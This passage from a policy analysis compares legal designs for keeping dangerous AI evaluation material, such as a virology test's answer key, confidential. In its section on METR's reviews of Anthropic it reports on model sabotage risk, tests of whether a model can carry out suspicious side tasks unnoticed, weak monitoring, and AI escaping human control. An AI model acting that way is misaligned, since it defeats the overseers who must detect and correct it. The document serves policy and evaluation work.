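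Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their rules to every scientist who creates new pathogen data, whether or not the government funds the work. UCNI covers only government information, so a statute modeled on it would not cover version B. Congress could instead invite the nonprofit to submit its test. A 2002 law on critical infrastructure takes this approach with companies that voluntarily tell the government about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. It exempts their submissions from FOIA and makes it a crime for federal employees to leak them. The nonprofit's own copy would remain unregulated, but it could share the test with CAISI without worrying that a FOIA request would make it public.

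The main weakness is delay. UCNI's final rule came more than three years after its statute. If an AI statute took as long to implement, several generations of models would come out first, and its guidance would then need frequent revision. Prison terms could also discourage academics from writing questions, since few would accept that risk for a modest fee.

### Agreements between evaluators and developers

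If the government does nothing new, contracts and trade secret law will continue to govern most test material. Whoever owns the material decides who sees it, and the recipients sign nondisclosure agreements. Proposals for this design are more developed than those for the others, mainly because evaluators want better access to companies' models.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels:

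- **AL1.** Evaluators can put questions to the model and read its replies, but they learn little about how the company built or tested it. This might be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2.** They also see some of the model's internal workings and receive substantial information. This suits a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- **AL3.** They have full access, including the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information. This suits a very large advance, or a release decision that depends on the test.

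The time available for testing also matters. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Deeper access makes tests more accurate but leaks more harmful. An evaluator may learn how to get past a model's safeguards, or unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions used in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them.

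Most of these precautions protect the developer from the evaluator, but the nonprofit in version B also needs protection from the developer. It would want the developer to promise not to train on the 300 questions, to delete its logs, and to show the answer key only to named staff. One agreement could contain both sets of promises, but a small nonprofit that wants early access to a model isn't in a strong position to insist on the ones that protect it.

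Biosecurity groups favor a similar approach for AI tools that design proteins or genomes. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes access tiers based on a tool's risk, with checks on who the users are. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's coauthors, similarly argues that legitimate researchers should have access to risky data, but that it shouldn't be posted where people can download it untraceably.

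#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence on how private agreements work. For each review, METR saw material that the public did not and then published its opinion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by undermining its users or developers. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version. METR read all five and judged whether the stated reasons for removing them were fair, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the passages affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable, although the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence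 METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions mattered more. METR had thought the company gave too little information about whether its training rewarded models for seeking power. After hearing more about the company's automated scan of its training tasks, METR downgraded this from a significant issue to a minor one. It also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Another answer revealed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly less confident in the company's other experiments.

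By May, METR had seen more non-public evidence on a different risk, that AI might speed up AI research in harmful ways. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but found the published evidence inadequate. It said it expected the company to revise the public version. Readers of the public report alone could not have known that a better argument existed.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

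The November assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less reassuring. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to share its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR judged the risk low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

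METR's experience shows that an outside group can read secret evidence, disagree with the company in public and tell readers how much it relied on evidence they can't see. None of this required a government marking. But readers could check most of the argument themselves in March, and by November they had to take much more of it on trust. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to depend on such trust, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Without them, she argues, an evaluator can't simply verify a company's claim the way an accountant verifies a balance sheet.

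The reviews are also weaker evidence about dangerous answer keys than about business secrets. Anthropic removed five passages from the sabotage report, but only one for public safety.

#### California's rule on redactions

California has turned part of this practice into law. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. But the published version must describe what kind of information was redacted and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so the state's attorney general may be able to examine it later.

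Without such a rule, companies can choose how much openness to promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 90% for its commitment to share evaluation results, including summaries for the public. It gave the policy 50% on replication because the company promised to release material on its safeguard tests but didn't require outsiders to repeat the tests.

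SB 53's redaction rule would be useful under any of the four designs, even though the law doesn't require developers to publish test questions and doesn't cover the nonprofit. For example, CAISI could publish the virology test's scores with a note that it had withheld twelve answers because they described how to produce a listed pathogen, and keep the originals for a later auditor.

A more basic weakness of private control is that neither party represents the public, and both the company and the evaluator have reasons to keep their relationship friendly. If they disagree about a dangerous transcript, the company can usually end the evaluator's access.

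### The virology test under each design

The table assumes that the nonprofit has sent CAISI a copy of version B. For the statute, it also assumes the voluntary submission rule described above.

| Design | Version | What is covered? | Who can repeat the test? | What does the public learn? | What does a leak cost the leaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing categories | A | Twelve answers | People CAISI approves | Any scores CAISI publishes, and whatever FOIA requests bring out | A job or contract; export penalties for sending the twelve abroad without a license |
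| Existing categories | B | Qualifying answers in CAISI's copy | Anyone the nonprofit chooses | Whatever the nonprofit publishes, and perhaps CAISI's copy through FOIA | The same for CAISI's copy; otherwise export penalties or damages, if they apply |
| New CUI category | A | Every item with a written finding of harm | People on CAISI's list | Scores and method, and perhaps the answer key through FOIA | A job or contract |
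| New CUI category | B | Harmful items in CAISI's copy | Anyone the nonprofit chooses | Whatever the nonprofit publishes, and perhaps CAISI's copy through FOIA | A job or contract for CAISI's copy; otherwise damages, if the leaker signed an agreement |
| Statute like UCNI | A | Every item that meets the harm test | People who need it for authorized work, and outside scientists with limited access | Scores, harmless questions and regular reports on restrictions | A fine, or prison for a willful leak |
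| Statute like UCNI | B | CAISI's copy | Anyone the nonprofit chooses | Whatever the nonprofit publishes, and CAISI's reports | A fine or prison for CAISI's copy; otherwise damages, if the leaker signed an agreement |
| Private agreements | A | Whatever the contract covers | People whom CAISI and the virologists admit | Whatever they publish, developers' SB 53 summaries and perhaps the answer key through FOIA | Damages and lost access |
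| Private agreements | B | All 300 answers, among people who sign | People whom the nonprofit admits | Whatever the nonprofit and developers publish, including SB 53 summaries | Damages and lost access |

Under every design, the nonprofit decides who gets its own copy of version B. The government can influence that decision mainly by offering something in return, such as a secure place to run the test or protection from FOIA. Stronger penalties for leaks do little to protect version B because they don't apply to the original.

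### Limits on controlling private research

Congress could try to go further and forbid the nonprofit to publish its answer key, but the First Amendment makes that difficult. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance.

The closest precedent is a 1979 case in which the government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb worked. Morland had no clearance and had relied on interviews and public sources, but the Atomic Energy Act treats weapon design information as secret no matter who produces it. The judge issued a temporary injunction, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. Then a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case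 before an appeals court could rule, and the magazine published the article.

An official who wanted to suppress version B could cite the injunction, but few laboratory tips are comparable to the design of a hydrogen bomb. The case also shows that an injunction achieves little when other people can work out the same facts.

A rule that covered everyone in advance would be harder to defend in court. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists review before publication as one way to enforce limits on dangerous AI work. High-risk organizations and researchers would submit their results to an authority first, which in the United States would amount to a licensing system for scientific speech. The proposed data levels avoid part of this problem because they restrict access to datasets and leave most papers alone. But the Supreme Court wrote in a 2011 case about pharmacy records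 that creating and disseminating information is speech, so restrictions on privately produced data might still face First Amendment review. Restrictions on exploits may face it too, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though the government has more room to regulate what code does than the ideas it expresses.

The government has more power to restrict what people publish if they have signed agreements with it. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review. He lost the profits from a book he had published without permission, even though the government did not claim that it contained classified information. Research contracts are a less certain basis for such restrictions. In 1991 a federal judge in Washington struck down a clause that let the National Institutes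 of Health stop Stanford researchers from publishing preliminary results of an artificial heart study. The judge thought the clause was too vague and did not accept that funding the research gave the agency control over what the scientists said about it.

This suggests that CAISI should write narrow terms for version A. A clause that covered the answer key and ended when the test was retired would be easier to defend than one that let an official block anything that might threaten public safety. CAISI also has an advantage over the heart researchers' sponsor, because the virologists would know from the start that it was buying a confidential test.

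A UCNI-style penalty may also be hard to enforce against the press. In 2001 the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, since he had no part in the recording. A reporter who received evidence of a rigged test could make the same argument, though it would be weaker if the reporter posted the whole answer key. Federal law already makes it a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent crime. That law would cover a would-be attacker who posted version B, but not a nonprofit that posted it to help other scientists.

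### Whether a middle tier would reduce secrecy

Supporters of a middle tier can argue that officials classify or bury test material because they have no good alternative. After Executive Order 14409, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, which was to last until the government had implemented the order. The article also says that CAISI had already published more than 40 evaluations, but that is probably the number completed, since NIST's count in May was of completed evaluations. The officials' reason, according to Catenaa's *White House restricts public AI safety reports amid security concerns*, was that published findings could expose sensitive information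 about the most advanced systems.

With a category for AI test material, CAISI could have withheld the sensitive parts and published the rest. It could also have shared the withheld parts with scientists who lack clearances, which classification would prevent. This access is a strong argument for the category in biology and chemistry, where many of the people best able to check an answer key work in universities.

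The opposing argument is that officials didn't need a new label to publish scores. Scores hardly help an attacker, and the order didn't require CAISI to withhold all of them. If officials stopped publication because they preferred secrecy, a CUI category would have given them a more respectable way to withhold scores. The audits of older labels give some support to this view, since employees often restricted documents with little training or supervision.

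A middle tier could also restrict work that researchers now publish. Other researchers have used the public questions in the WMDP benchmark to test ways of removing dangerous knowledge from models. If Nathaniel Li and colleagues had written those questions under a federal contract with a category for AI test material, a cautious official might have controlled the whole set, because nobody would have blamed the official for the research this prevented.

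The order limits how much classification a middle tier could prevent, because it already requires a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. Some secrecy about those capabilities is easy to defend. A columnist at Semafor argued that the real use of the review framework is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The order doesn't require biology and chemistry tests to be secret, so a middle tier has a better chance of keeping them unclassified.

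For the cyber benchmark, reformers have focused on adding outside checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, because they have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and the extra step would take time. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, a term that currently has no public definition.

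These reforms would make the government more likely to find errors in a classified test, but the public would learn little more about the results. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August wanted more openness. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they asked for a public framework with a sound technical basis. The article also warns that a classified process could favor the largest companies, which have the security staff and government contacts to take part.

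Whether a middle tier increased or reduced secrecy would depend a good deal on what officials had to do before using it. If they could mark whole documents by type, such as "AI evaluation records", they would probably restrict a lot of harmless material. If they had to write a reason for each restricted answer and publish the scores regardless, restricting an answer would take more work than releasing it, and they would be less tempted to overuse the tier. An official determined to hide an embarrassing result could still classify it, or simply not publish it, as CAISI's experience in June shows.
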